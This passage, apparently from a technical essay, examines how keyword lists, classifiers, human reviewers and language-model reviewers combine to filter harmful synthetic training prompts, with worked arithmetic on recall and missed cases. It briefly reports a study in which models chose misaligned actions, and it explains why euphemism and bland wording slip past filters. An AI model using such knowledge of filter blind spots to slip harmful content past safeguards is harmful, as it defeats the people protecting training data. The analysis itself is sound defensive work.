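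Even with the strict threshold, a random sample of what the weak filter removed includes a news story on oil prices that mentions Covid, an article on a basketball tournament cancelled in 2020, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer, which has no visible connection with biology. EleutherAI says its filters probably have high false positive rates.

### A list tuned to perfect recall

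Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) used a hand-written word list to remove text about AI systems from training data, to test whether models behave worse after training on many accounts of AI behaving badly. The list covers general discussion of AI as well as negatively portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. They developed it using 529 labelled documents, aiming to flag all 230 that the filter should catch while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later training stage.

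Perfect recall on those 230 documents does not show what the list's recall would be on others. Suppose that a first draft catches 207 of them, or 90%. The builder reads the 23 misses and adds one word from each to the list. Recall on the 230 documents is now 100%, whatever the words are. Recall on new documents also rises if the added words are general terms for the subject, but it stays at 90% if each word is peculiar to its own document, such as the name of a minor character in one story. The builder cannot tell from the 230 documents which has happened.

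The share of data flagged is more trustworthy because it comes from the whole training set, but it doesn't measure precision. If 3% of the text discussed AI, for example, precision could be at most about a third.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the filtered data. On one set of test questions, it chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The list must have removed a fair amount of relevant text to have that effect, but its recall could still be anywhere within a wide range.

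A developer can avoid the tuning problem by setting some labelled prompts aside before building the list. With 500 harmful prompts, the developer could take terms from 350 and test on the other 150, but could not then add terms from the 150 and report the improved score. Prompts from the same model are likely to repeat certain phrases, as the WMDP papers do, so test prompts from another model, or on topics not used to build the list, would give a more realistic figure.

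## Why send a match to a person when the classifier calls it safe?

In the final phase of EleutherAI's training, the classifier cleared a little under half of the documents that the term list had flagged. Most of those were probably harmless, but the classifier's decision is final in a cascade, so any dangerous document it misjudged went into the training data even though the list had caught it. If a person reviews every match, a dangerous document that the list catches gets into the training data only if the reviewer misjudges it.

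Sending people the matches that the classifier calls safe gives them much more to read. In the invented set of 100,000 prompts, the keyword screen produces 8,410 matches, and the classifier would clear 7,948 of them. Whether people should read those 7,948 depends on how many are harmful, which depends largely on whether the two screens tend to miss the same things.

### Tests in series and in parallel

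Medical researchers have worked out the arithmetic of combining diagnostic tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, distinguish serial testing, in which only some patients go on to a second test, from parallel testing, in which everyone takes both. They also describe two rules for combining the results: "believe the negative", which counts a patient as ill only if both tests are positive, and "believe the positive", which requires only one positive test. By their account, Hershey and colleagues were among the first to describe test sequences algebraically, and found that an extra test can sometimes make the whole sequence worse.

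When the two tests in a cascade disagree, the negative result stands. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tropical diseases, gives the usual reason for testing in this order: a sensitive test goes first so that few ill people are missed, and a more specific, often expensive test then has to confirm only the positives. EleutherAI's filter follows the same design, which works well as long as the second test rarely misses a true case, because no later step would correct the error.

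Write Rk for the recall of the keyword screen and Rc for the recall of the classifier. Suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that a harmful prompt missed by the list is no more likely than any other harmful prompt to get past the classifier. Then:

recall if both must flag = Rk × Rc

recall if either may flag = 1 − (1 − Rk) × (1 − Rc)

The same formulas give the combined false positive rates if the two false positive rates take the place of the recalls. On the invented set, they produce the following figures. (The counts are averages, hence the halves.)

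| | Classifier alone | Both must flag | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 76.5% | 98.5% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.08% | 8.92% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 425 | 382.5 | 492.5 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 995 | 80 | 8,875 |
| All prompts flagged | 1,420 | 462 | 9,368 |
| Precision | 29.9% | 83% | 5.3% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 75 | 117.5 | 7.5 |

The cascade has lower recall than either screen alone. The list correctly flags 450 harmful prompts, but the classifier then calls 67.5 of them safe. Sending every match to a person catches those too, and adding the classifier's own flags leaves only 7.5 harmful prompts missed, but people have to read 9,368 prompts instead of 462.

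Of the 7,948 keyword matches that the classifier labels safe, one in 118 is harmful. That is a low yield, but among all the prompts the classifier labels safe, only about one in 1,300 is harmful. A keyword match raises the odds that a prompt is harmful by a factor of 11.25, whether or not the classifier has already labeled it safe, because the keyword screen's errors are independent of the classifier's.

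### When both screens miss the same prompts

Researchers commonly assume that the errors of different medical tests are independent, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers usually don't report how the errors are related. That assumption is probably too optimistic for a keyword screen and a classifier. Both read the same text, and a harmful request in bland, everyday words may get past both.

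The correction is a single term, c, the covariance between the two screens' results on harmful prompts. It equals the share of harmful prompts that both screens miss, minus the share that they would both miss if their errors were independent. The formulas then become, in the form given in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, on tests for a disease of sheep:

recall if both must flag = Rk × Rc + c

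recall if either may flag = 1 − [(1 − Rk) × (1 − Rc) + c]

In the invented set, the list misses 50 of the 500 harmful prompts and the classifier misses 75. If their errors were independent, both would miss 7.5 of the same prompts, or 1.5%. Suppose instead that both miss 40, or 8%. Then c is 0.065, and the recall of "either may flag" falls from 98.5% to 92%. The cascade's recall rises from 76.5% to 83%, because the classifier now calls only 35 of the list's correct matches safe. Reviewers would still read about 7,900 matches that the classifier had called safe, and one in 226 would be harmful.

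*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* likewise notes that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients the first missed. Here, the list catches 90% of all harmful prompts but only 47% (35 of 75) of those that got past the classifier. A developer deciding whether to override the classifier needs the 47% figure, but the recall figures that developers publish for term lists are, like the 90%, measured on all the harmful texts in a test set.

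The keyword list misses 50 harmful prompts, so it can share at most 50 misses with the classifier. This limit corresponds to the upper bound on c in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, which is the smaller of the two recalls minus their product, here 0.085. At that bound, sending every match to a person catches 25 harmful prompts that the classifier calls safe. If the two screens shared no misses, it would catch 75. The amount of reading for reviewers is almost the same in both cases.

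Tests miss few of the same cases when they respond to different evidence. *Aggregating multiple test results* gives the example of two Covid tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus may be gone, so each test tends to be positive when the other is negative.

At the opposite extreme, doctors repeat the same test. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed results from patients who had twice taken a bowel cancer test that detects traces of blood in stool. The first test found nine of ten cancers. If errors were independent, the two tests together should have found 99%, but the second missed the same patient, so the combined figure stayed at 90%. With only ten cancers, the uncertainty interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Still, the result makes sense, because a second search for blood would not help with a tumour that isn't bleeding. The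 correlation between the two results among cancer patients was 0.67, so the correlation of 0.61 produced by forty shared misses in the invented set is plausible.

False alarms can overlap too, which reduces the number of harmless cases flagged. In the same patients, 18.9% of those without cancer would have been expected to test positive at least once if the results were independent, but 13.6% did. Overlap would help the invented screens much less, because the list produces most of the false alarms by itself. Even if every harmless prompt that the classifier flags also contained a listed word, people would still have 7,960 harmless prompts to read.

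### A string match beside a trained classifier

The filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing this on text about weapons. Adding a list of named entities to a trained classifier helped little, so the list probably caught few of the items the classifier missed.

That would not be surprising, because the classifier has presumably already learned the best-known names. The researchers trained it on labelled examples of harmful text, and it scored 0.94 out of 1 on their synthetic test documents on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

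But the experiment could not have detected a modest gain from adding the keyword list. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, the classifier alone lowered the trained model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Each figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If the list had added 10% to the dangerous text that the classifier found, and accuracy had fallen in proportion, the score would have dropped by another 0.3 points, which is within the margin. So the result suggests that the classifier did not miss a large amount of weapons text that the list could find, but it may have missed a small amount.

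Their two-step filter is a better argument for overriding a classifier, because it failed to reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons. The second step was a larger model with written rules for what counts as harmful, and its F1 on the test documents was 0.96. Yet the model trained with this filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained without a filter, though the difference may be noise. If the second step could clear what the first had flagged, as "two-step" suggests, it was probably undoing correct flags on real documents, which a developer who looked only at the test scores would have had no reason to expect.

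### Word lists and pictures of children

One proposal for stopping image generators from producing sexual images of children is to remove all pictures of children from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children, some of which search the caption for words. The setting is quite different from synthetic prompts, but the researchers could count hits and misses directly because, unlike in most other studies, people had labelled a set of items whether or not any screen flagged them.

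They built three word lists. The shortest contains only "child" and "children". A list of 211 terms adds words that mostly refer to someone under 18, such as "toddler" and "girl". A list of 556 terms also includes words that usually mean something else, such as "lamb", "monkey" and "munchkin". The program searched captions for the terms either as whole words or as strings that could appear anywhere, even inside longer words.

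The table gives results on 9,937 captioned images of people, 1,675 of which show a child. The image model is LLaVA-7B, which answers questions about pictures.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terms, whole words | 10.6% | 0.3% | 88.1% |
| 211 terms, whole words | 39.5% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| 556 terms, whole words | 46.0% | 6.7% | 58.3% |
| Image model, picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
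| Image model, picture and caption | 89.8% | 13.0% | 58.4% |
| Image model with caption, or 556 terms anywhere | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The best combination has recall six points higher than the model that saw only the picture, but its precision is 35.2%, down from 62.0%. Letting the model read the caption raised recall by 1.9 points, and adding the list raised it by another 4.1. The list caught about 69 more pictures of children but added roughly 1,800 false alarms, or 26 for each additional picture caught.

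Many of those false alarms came from the matching rule. Creţu and colleagues tested two rules for the long list, using a slightly stronger version of the image model. Matching whole words raised recall from 90.6% to 92.1%, with about 18 false alarms for each additional child found. Matching anywhere, even inside longer words, raised recall to 94.0%, but with about 44 false alarms for each further child. A language model that read the captions did slightly better than the whole-word list, with 92.3% recall and fewer false alarms, but it needs far more computation than a string search.

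The long list and the stronger image model also tended to miss the same pictures. The list, matching whole words, found 46% of all the pictures of children but only 16% of those the model had missed. If their errors had been independent, their combined recall would have been about 95%, but the researchers measured 92.1%.

The images and their labels came from Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. In their own test, a language model that read only captions found 45.9% of the children, and a commercial tool that estimates age from faces found 64.1%. If the two tools' errors had been independent, together they would have found 80.6%, but they found 75.3%. The combined false alarm rate was 8.2%, as independence predicts. The face tool missed children whose faces were hidden, and the language model missed children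 the caption didn't mention, such as one at a film premiere. A child in the background is probably hard for both to detect.

In a smaller test set, with 237 pictures of children and 1,748 without, a word list helped more when the classifier had not been given the captions. The image model, which was given the captions, missed 34 of the children. Adding the long list with whole-word matching caught one of those but added about 68 false alarms. The commercial face tool, which was not given the captions, missed 33. The same list caught seven of those and added about 66 false alarms. The counts are small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect, because a word list adds little when the classifier already uses the captions.

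A classifier for synthetic prompts is like the image model that also receives the caption, because its input includes every word the keyword list checks. The list can still help when the classifier misclassifies a text, but it has no separate source of evidence.

Creţu and colleagues chose high recall for their filter and deleted every image the combination flagged. This removed 27.2% of a collection of 2.27 million images, although only about 7% of the collection shows children. If people had reviewed the flagged images instead, they would have had to look at about 617,000.

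### A classifier that flags too much

Sometimes the classifier also flags harmless text, as an overly broad word list does. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier from Maini and colleagues that scores web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They treated a score of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of documents. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-read samples of the flagged documents.

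Of 975 documents with a score of 5, the stronger model confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, source code, spam and records of who owns a web address. In the lower bands, it raised only 3 of 1,000 documents to severe, and it lowered the scores of 85% of documents scored 3 and 98% of those scored 4. Minder and colleagues could tolerate these false alarms because they had a model add a short comment to each flagged document instead of deleting it, and a needless comment on a data sheet does little harm.

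The 3 in 1,000 might seem to show that a classifier like this hardly ever underrates a document, and that overriding its "safe" verdicts would be a waste of effort. But both samples came from documents that the classifier had already flagged. Overriding it would matter for documents that scored 0, 1 or 2, and the audit included none of those, as Minder and colleagues point out themselves. (Capture-recapture methods can sometimes estimate what two screens both missed, under strong assumptions.)

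Even a very low rate of severe documents can matter in a large group. About 1.0% of all documents scored 5, and 3.7% scored 3 or 4. If the samples are typical, 100,000 documents would include about 27 severe ones that scored 5 and 11 that scored 3 or 4. A developer who acted only on 5s would then miss more than a quarter of the severe documents that scored 3 or higher. The estimate of 11 is extrapolated from three documents and relies on a model's judgement instead of a person's, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. More than 95,000 of the 100,000 documents would score below 3. If just one in 1,000 of those were severe, they would outnumber the 38 severe documents estimated above by more than two to one.

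The false alarms also suggest that this classifier reacts more to alarming vocabulary than to meaning. A safety data sheet is full of words like "toxic" and "fatal if inhaled". If so, a list of similar words would mostly flag the same texts as the classifier, and most texts it calls safe would contain no such words. Sending matches to a person despite a "safe" label would then add little reading, but it would also catch few texts that the classifier wrongly called safe.

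### Which verdicts are worth overriding

A developer who has enough reviewers to read 9,368 prompts could instead drop the keyword screen and lower the classifier's threshold until it flags 9,368 by itself. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width, a classifier with 85% recall at a 1% false positive rate would then reach about 97.8% recall. That is close to the 98.5% for the two screens together when their errors are independent, and well above the 92% when they share 40 misses.

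A classifier can confidently give a harmful prompt about the same score as a request for a soup recipe. Lowering the threshold won't catch that prompt, but a keyword match can. The scores of harmful prompts that the classifier is known to have missed can help show whether keyword matches need review regardless of score. If most of these prompts score just under the threshold, lowering it will catch them with less reading than reviewing every keyword match. If many score near zero and contain listed words, sending matches to a person regardless of score will catch harmful prompts that the classifier would miss at any reasonable threshold.

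A classifier is more likely to make confident mistakes when it has seen few examples of the hazard, as when a general safety model is applied to a specialist subject or a toxin has only recently become a concern. The risk is also higher when the developer has tested the classifier only on documents unlike the real ones, as happened with the two-step filter. If the classifier was trained on many examples of the same hazard and tested on prompts from the same pipeline, a keyword list will have far fewer mistakes to catch.

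The value of this review depends on the listed words as much as on the classifier. If the words are common in harmless text, as the names of bacteria are in microbiology, nearly all the matches that the classifier clears will be harmless, and reading them is mostly wasted effort. Review is more worthwhile for a short list of names that hardly ever appear in harmless text. Suppose such a list has a recall of only 30% in the invented set, but a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 150 harmful prompts and about 50 harmless ones. With independent errors, the classifier would clear about 22 of the harmful prompts and 49 of the harmless ones, so people would read about 70 extra prompts, nearly a third of them harmful. The broad list would catch three times as many of the harmful prompts that the classifier clears, but would require more than 100 times as much reading. Even if the short list caught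 only 5 such prompts instead of 22, because it and the classifier tend to miss the same ones, reviewers would read only about 11 prompts for each harmful one they found.

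## How reliable are the people who review the matches?

One person reading the 8,410 matches in the invented set at 30 seconds each would need about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. They would spend most of that time on harmless prompts, which make up roughly 19 in 20 of the matches. The arithmetic so far has assumed that reviewers recognise every harmful prompt they read, but people miss some, and they miss more when harmful prompts are rare.

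### What people miss when harm is rare

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this with an artificial search task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that people missed 7% of targets when the target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. A line through these rates, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale, gives a miss rate of about 20% for the matches in the invented set, so the examples below use a reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful prompts.

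Trained readers show the effect too. Kunar describes a test in which researchers slipped a mammogram known to contain a cancer into a clinic's ordinary workload, and the readers missed it 30% of the time. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found when half the cases contained one. There is less evidence on text, but it shows the same pattern. In a simulated office job with 300 emails, cyberattacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. At that rate each person received only about three attacks.

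The effect may also occur with prompts. Part of the usual explanation is that people stop searching a picture too soon, which doesn't apply to a 12-word question, but people also demand more evidence before they report something rare, and that can happen with any material. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of individual white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The students were novices at a difficult task, so reviewers would probably miss a smaller share of blunt requests for a nerve agent. Their miss rate may be closer to the students' for technical questions whose subject a layperson wouldn't recognise.

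Majority voting made detection slightly worse. If three readers each recognise a harmful item with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At the students' rate of 48.9%, a majority of three would find 48.4% of harmful items. Deleting every prompt that at least one of the three flags would catch 87%, though real readers tend to miss the same items and so would catch fewer. For synthetic prompts, deleting on a single flag usually makes more sense, because the few extra harmless prompts it removes are easy to replace.

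Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them after one in four trials whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. Shorter review sessions are worth trying, although the experiment did not test them.

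### Planting known harmful prompts in the queue

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several other remedies that did not remove the effect, such as making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had yet to look at. The researchers had more success when they added pictures that always contained a target. Fifty students searched 250 regular pictures, 10% of which contained a target, with 50 of the extra pictures scattered among them. After each extra picture, the program showed the student where the target was. The students found more of the targets in the regular pictures than they did without the extras, and false alarms stayed rare.

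A developer could do the same with harmful prompts. Planting 1,540 of them among the 8,410 matches would raise the share of harmful prompts to 20% and add about 13 hours of reading. If planted prompts reduce misses as much as real ones do, the line through the earlier miss rates suggests that reviewers would miss about 12% of harmful prompts instead of about 20%. The developer would also learn what share of the planted prompts each reviewer catches. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and managers can track how many each screener finds.

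The planted prompts need to resemble the ones reviewers are supposed to find. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted letters. Planting prompts about nerve agents may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice one about a pathogen. The easiest prompts to plant are harmful ones the classifier has already caught, but those are the kind it detects. Prompts it is known to have missed would be better practice.

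Epping and colleagues ran a related study with 290 users of a commercial labelling app. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the feedback images had the same proportion, users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the proportion in the feedback images to half reduced misses but increased false alarms.

The larger gain came from asking some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers, and corrected the average, each time with the formula

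ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. They estimated α and β from images with known answers. If people habitually give harmful items too low a probability, the correction shifts their answers up. With feedback at 20%, this method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells at a false alarm rate of about 3%, while pooling nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Nine readings of all 8,410 matches would take about 630 hours, so a developer would have to reserve the method for doubtful prompts.

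### How far reviewers agree

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compares ways for lawyers to find relevant documents in large collections, using data from a 2009 public evaluation of search methods. Two teams that combined human judgement with software got better recall and precision than the official assessors would have got by reading the whole collection. This undermines the assumption, once held by many lawyers, that reading everything by hand is the most reliable method, though it doesn't show that all software would do as well.

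The comparison with legal work is reasonable but limited. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) treats legal review and content moderation as similar tasks because both involve finding nearly all the relevant items in a large body of text. But a lawyer judges whether an email is relevant to a case, which may be harder or easier than judging whether a question is dangerous.

In a more recent study, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had one experienced reviewer screen 1,131 titles and abstracts for a literature review. A team of four trained assistants screened the same records, each reading a different part. The reviewer and the team each found between 82% and 83% of the 316 papers that later proved eligible, but they agreed on only 72.8% of the records and differed on about 308. Chance alone would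 have produced about 51% agreement, which gives a kappa (agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect) of 0.447.

Even the recall is slightly overstated, because the researchers checked only papers that at least one of four screenings had let through. Prevalence was also at least 28%, far higher than in a queue of keyword matches.

Raw agreement between reviewers can be high simply because harmful prompts are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of prompts at random will agree on about 98% of them, nearly always that a prompt is safe. To check whether two reviewers share a standard, a developer can take the prompts that at least one of them flagged and count how many both flagged.

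Some disagreement comes from differences between reviewers rather than carelessness. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses four datasets of harmful language that keep each annotator's label. Annotators' attitudes to the particular item may explain more of the variation in labels than broad traits such as gender. One recommendation is to assign extra annotators to contested items and to choose people with relevant experience, such as women for slurs against women. For a question about growing bacteria, the relevant experience is probably laboratory work.

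### Whether reviewers should see the score

People tend to rely on a machine's output when judging something themselves, which is called automation bias. It can affect radiologists who use software that draws a box around a suspected tumour. In earlier experiments that Kunar summarises, a correct box helped people find cancers, but people missed far more cancers than usual when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing.

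Kunar then tested whether it matters when people see the software's box. Volunteers without medical training read 1,000 mammograms under each condition, 100 of them with a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20, and drew no box on the other 20. People who searched the image before seeing the box missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw it from the start, with no increase in false alarms. When the box was optional, volunteers asked for it on only 34% of trials.

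This supports hiding the classifier score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. But reviewers may read less carefully if they expect the software to correct them. Du-Crow and colleagues, whose work Kunar cites, tracked eye movements and found that people looked at less of an image on the first pass when they knew the software's marks would follow. Never showing the score avoids this problem.

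For keyword matches that the classifier labels safe, the argument for hiding the score is stronger than the medical evidence alone suggests, because the classifier is wrong about every harmful prompt in that group. A low score can help reviewers clear the harmless prompts faster, but it can only mislead them about the harmful ones. Hiding the score won't achieve much if reviewers know that the classifier labeled every prompt in the queue safe. Mixing in planted harmful prompts at least gives them a reason to doubt that label.

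A highlighted keyword may cause a similar problem. It is more like the radiologist's box than a score is, because it directs attention to one place. In a long prompt, a reviewer might see "anthrax", notice that the sentence is about a vaccine, and skip the next paragraph. Showing the highlight only after a first reading would probably reduce that risk but slow the review somewhat.

### Who may overrule whom

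If the keyword list and the classifier make independent errors, together they flag 492.5 of the 500 harmful prompts. If a reviewer then reads every flagged prompt, can clear any of them, and recognises 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer removes only 394. Deleting everything the classifier flags, with no keyword list or reviewers, would remove 425.

The review made the dataset worse because reviewers cleared some prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged as harmful. Reviewers would need to recognise more than 86% of the harmful prompts to match the classifier alone.

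The developer can avoid this by deleting every prompt the classifier flags before review and giving reviewers only the remaining keyword matches. Reviewers then find 54 of the 67.5 harmful prompts in their queue, and the total removed rises to 479. Review is no longer unconditional, because the 462 prompts that both screens flagged are deleted without it. But a person still reviews every keyword match that the classifier doesn't flag.

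| Rule | Reading time | Harmful prompts removed | Harmless prompts deleted unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete classifier flags, no review | 0 hours | 425 | 995 |
| People read all flags and may clear any | 78 hours | 394 | 0 |
| Delete classifier flags, people read other matches | 66 hours | 479 | 995 |
| As above, but two people who agree may clear a classifier flag | 90 hours | 462 | 0 |

The third rule leaves reviewers about 7,950 prompts, of which 0.85% are harmful, so they would probably recognise fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. If they recognise 70%, in line with the 30% miss rate at 1% prevalence, the total number of harmful prompts removed is 472. If they recognise 50%, it is 459. The total can't fall below 425, however many they miss, because reviewers can't reverse a deletion.

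The gain is smaller when the list and the classifier miss some of the same harmful prompts, but the rules rank the same. If 40 get past both, the third rule removes 453 harmful prompts and the second removes 368.

A reviewer should therefore be allowed to delete a prompt that the classifier marks as safe, but should need a second opinion to clear one it flags. This loses 995 harmless prompts, which is usually tolerable for synthetic data. If most of them come from one subject, such as microbiology, the fourth rule may be worth its extra 24 hours. It requires two people to read each of the 1,420 prompts the classifier flags, and it reduces the loss to 462 harmless prompts if their errors are independent. Because 30% of the prompts in that queue are harmful, the reviewers should miss fewer of them than in the other queue.

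### Specialists, the law and reviewers' welfare

All of these figures assume a reviewer who could recognise a harmful prompt by paying attention. With technical material, attention may not be enough. A question about the particle size of a dried powder could concern milk or a biological weapon, and a general reviewer may have no idea which details matter. (Even a specialist judges what a text says, and may not foresee what a model will learn from it.)

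The practical answer is to let reviewers say they don't know. Figalová and colleagues gave their reviewers an "unclear" option and sent those records forward with the accepted ones. Prompts marked unclear could similarly go to a specialist. If reviewers marked 5% of the 7,948 prompts unclear and a specialist spent two minutes on each, that would take about 13 hours. If no specialist is available, deleting the unclear prompts is safer.

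Some material should not reach an ordinary reviewer. Possessing indecent images of children is a crime in the UK and the US, and even downloading a file to check it can be an offence. The law on written material is different and varies more between countries, so a developer needs legal advice before setting up a review queue that might contain such material.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that use its models, recommends registering with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which takes reports in the US, or with a local hotline. It also recommends choosing in advance who reviews suspected material and who decides what to do about it. The guide is not legal advice, and it covers products whose users upload content, so parts of it don't apply to text a developer generates in-house.

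For larger or riskier services, OpenAI suggests human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals", with tools that limit unnecessary exposure. Sending every keyword match to a person doesn't fit that advice well. For sexual material involving children, the developer can tell the generating model to avoid the subject, delete text matches unread where the law allows, and have a small trained team handle anything that may need reporting.

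Lawful material can also hurt the people who read it. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) warns that moderators who see extreme content may suffer lasting psychological damage. It proposes blurring images to find out how little moderators need to see to judge them correctly. *HateBuffer* (2025) applies a similar idea to text by modifying hate speech before moderators read it, and suggests that this may also encourage more careful decisions.

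Softening the language could work for abuse, because a reader can often recognise the hostility without the slur. It suits weapons prompts less well, because the reviewer has to see the technical detail that makes a prompt dangerous. Those prompts are also less likely to be distressing than descriptions of torture or suicide.

Deleting the prompts the classifier flags, without anyone reading them, protects reviewers as well as the dataset. Reviewers then see about 68 harmful prompts instead of 493, a reduction of 86%. Planted prompts would add back some of that exposure, so a developer who uses them should choose less disturbing subjects where possible.

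### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review every match without fatigue. If each prompt goes in a separate request, the hundreds of harmless prompts before it can't affect the answer, so the low-prevalence effect shouldn't arise in the form that affects people. But the model may make the same mistakes as the classifier, and letting it clear matches turns the arrangement back into a cascade.

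Figalová and colleagues ran the same 1,131 records through several commercial models in March 2026. GPT-5.4, given about 100 records at a time, found 82.6% of the eligible papers and kept about as many records as the human reviewers, who kept 42–45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 83.9% but kept 56.7% of all the records. When GPT-5.4 received all the records in one file, it found only 66.8% of the eligible papers. That drop is a good reason to give a model few prompts at a time, although the comparison was not a controlled test of batch size.

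Running the same model twice helped only a little. Two GPT-5.4 runs with identical instructions disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Keeping everything that either run kept would have raised recall from about 83% to about 87%, compared with 97% if their errors had been independent. The two runs agreed with each other on 92% of records, while GPT-5.4 agreed with the two human screenings on 71% and 74%, about as often as the people agreed with each other. A person and a model are therefore likely to catch more of each other's misses than two runs of one model, even when their recall is the same.

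Large platforms already use or test models for similar labelling work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Pinterest has language models label the samples because violations are rare and human labelling is expensive. A few wrong labels shift Pinterest's estimate only slightly, but a reviewer who wrongly marks a harmful prompt "safe" lets it into the training data.

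*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024), a Google study, considers three jobs for a language model: filtering out harmless comments, quickly escalating harmful ones, and giving human raters useful context. Its test data had 40,000 comments that broke Google's rules and 10,000 that did not. Precision on that set is a poor guide to precision in a queue where under 1% of the prompts are harmful. For keyword matches, filtering out harmless items is the riskiest of the three jobs because it is a cascade.

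It is safer to have the model check the prompts that a person has already cleared. Under the third rule in the table, the reviewer lets through 13.5 harmful prompts. A model with 80% recall and independent errors would catch about 11 of those, raising the total removed from 479 to about 490. If it also flagged 3% of the harmless prompts in the queue, it would raise about 236 false alarms. Deleting all the flagged prompts would lose little useful data. Sending them back to a person would take about two hours, and the person could clear the 11 harmful ones again.

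## Why do paraphrase and euphemism get past a keyword list?

Human and model reviewers can only judge the prompts that reach their queue. In the invented set, 50 of the 500 harmful prompts contain no listed word, so the keyword screen never sends them for review. The screen compares strings of characters, but a prompt is harmful because of its meaning, which people can word in many ways. In the 1980s, researchers at Bell Laboratories measured how much that wording varies.

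### How often two people choose the same word

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously use for things in five subject areas. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

The same researchers had already published detailed results in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). They asked 48 secretarial and high school students to tell a typist how to correct a text, 337 university students to describe common objects, 30 homemakers to categorise goods for sale, and 24 cooks to index 188 recipes. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose word i for a thing, two people choose the same word with probability Σ pᵢ². The table shows how often a system would recognise a new user's word if it knew one or three words for each thing.

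| What people named | One person's word | Three guessed words | Three most popular words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five editing operations | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| Common objects | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Goods for sale | 14% | 34% | 45% |
| Recipes | 18% | 45% | 58% |

Choosing the three words from data on what people say, instead of guessing them, added 11 to 16 points. No single word could do very well. The agreement rate is a sum that includes the square of the most popular word's share, so that share can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate. For recipes, that limit is √0.18, or about 42%.

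Experts were no better at guessing other people's words. Expert cooks who wrote index words for other experts agreed with each other 11% of the time, while novices who wrote for novices agreed 32% of the time. Each group had only four people, so the gap may be partly chance. Still, a developer who asks a biologist for terms will get the correct names, which may not be the words used in the prompts.

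These percentages don't estimate a keyword screen's recall, because they come from comparing one word with one to three others, while a screen compares every word in a prompt with a list of perhaps thousands. Many hazards also have a technical name with few alternatives, so a list probably does best on prompts that name a substance or an organism and worst on prompts about an action or a purpose, which English has many words for.

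### Seven kinds of miss

The table gives a harmless or already published example of each kind.

| Kind of miss | On the list | In the text | If the builder adds the missing wording |
|---|---|---|---|
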